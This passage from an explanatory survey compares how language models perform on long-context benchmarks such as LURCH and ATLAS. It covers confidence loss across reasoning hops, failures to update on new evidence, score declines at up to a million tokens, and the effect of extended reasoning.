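| Model | Change per hop |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.9 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | −6.4 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | −6.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −5.6 points |
| Gemma-4, mixture-of-experts version | −3.9 points |

The other four, which include GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning, showed no clear change. GPT-5.1's confidence rose by 2.9 points per hop, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A model can lose confidence and still answer correctly. If it starts at 95% and loses six points per hop, its confidence in the correct answer is still 77% after three hops. More hops also require larger trees with more rules to read, so some of the loss may come from the extra text.

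A model can stay confident over many hops and still use new evidence poorly. On another set of problems, which used chains of general rules instead of trees, GPT-5.1 answered 97.0% of the questions correctly when an update supported its current "yes", but only 3.5% when an update should have changed that "yes". GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of such updates as weakening the conclusion, but answered only 20.3% of the corresponding questions correctly. The evidence was right next to the question in these cases. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these questions rose from 30.7% to 87.3% when it could reason at length before answering, consistent with the benefit of writing out intermediate steps in multiplication.

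### Up to a million tokens

LURCH stops at 256,000 tokens, and many models now accept far more. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, with tasks that include retrieval, counting, multi-step reasoning, code and memory of long conversations. For each task they average the scores *s* over the lengths ℓ, giving each stretch between two neighbouring lengths a weight in proportion to its width:

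$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{\ell_n - \ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\ell_{i+1} - \ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i) + s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

Each length is double the one before, so the stretch from 512,000 to a million tokens makes up half of the average. An overall score then combines three groups of tasks. One group contains questions at their original length, and its scores are the same whatever the range, so the overall score understates how much a model declines.

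Most models' scores fell gradually as inputs grew to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some continued to decline slowly and others dropped sharply. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens. When the input doubled to 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4 and GLM-4.7 from 30.1 to 7.0. Some of these sudden drops probably have nothing to do with attention over long distances, because the test program cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's context window, so the model may never have received the evidence.

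Scores depended heavily on the type of task. The retrieval test hides eight similar items in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the right one exactly. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 on this test over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 47.3 over lengths up to a million, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85.0 to 49.7. Both models averaged about 98 over the full range when they had to classify an item after reading many labelled examples. A model can overlook many examples and still classify correctly, but confusing two similar items even once ruins a retrieval answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect lookups in prompts full of drug measurements fit this pattern, because each question matched exactly one fact.

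Huang and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, declined less than others. The loss from the shorter to the longer range was below 25% for 11 of the 15 reasoning models, whereas it ranged from 20% to 61% for the rest. They present this as a correlation, and the comparison mixes many kinds of model, since the reasoning group contains all the leading commercial ones. Three open models appear in both groups, which allows a fairer comparison:

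| Model | Reasoning | Overall score up to 128,000 tokens | Overall score up to a million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | on | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | 63.1 | 50.6 | 20% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | on | 64.3 | 47.1 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | off | 60.1 | 40.6 | 32% |
| GLM-5 | on | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31% |
| GLM-5 | off | 49.5 | 37.3 | 25% |

Reasoning raised every score, but two of the three models lost a larger share of their score on longer inputs with reasoning than without it. Writing out intermediate steps seems to help at all lengths rather than specifically with long inputs.

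Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score on inputs of up to a million tokens, at 70.5, compared with 77.1 on inputs of up to 128,000. Its average on the basic tasks of retrieval, counting and multi-step reasoning fell from 89.0 to 77.2. GPT-5.5 did about as well on these tasks (89.4 and 78.6), while Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell further (from 86.4 to 66.3). In practice, the best models of spring 2026 were limited less by the size of the window than by tasks that require telling similar items apart or checking every part of a very long input.

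These figures are already dated. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra accept up to a million tokens, but none of LURCH, ATLAS, PredicateLongBench and DERELAB includes them. Of the four benchmarks, LURCH has published scores for the newest models, but its longest documents fill only about a quarter of a million-token window.
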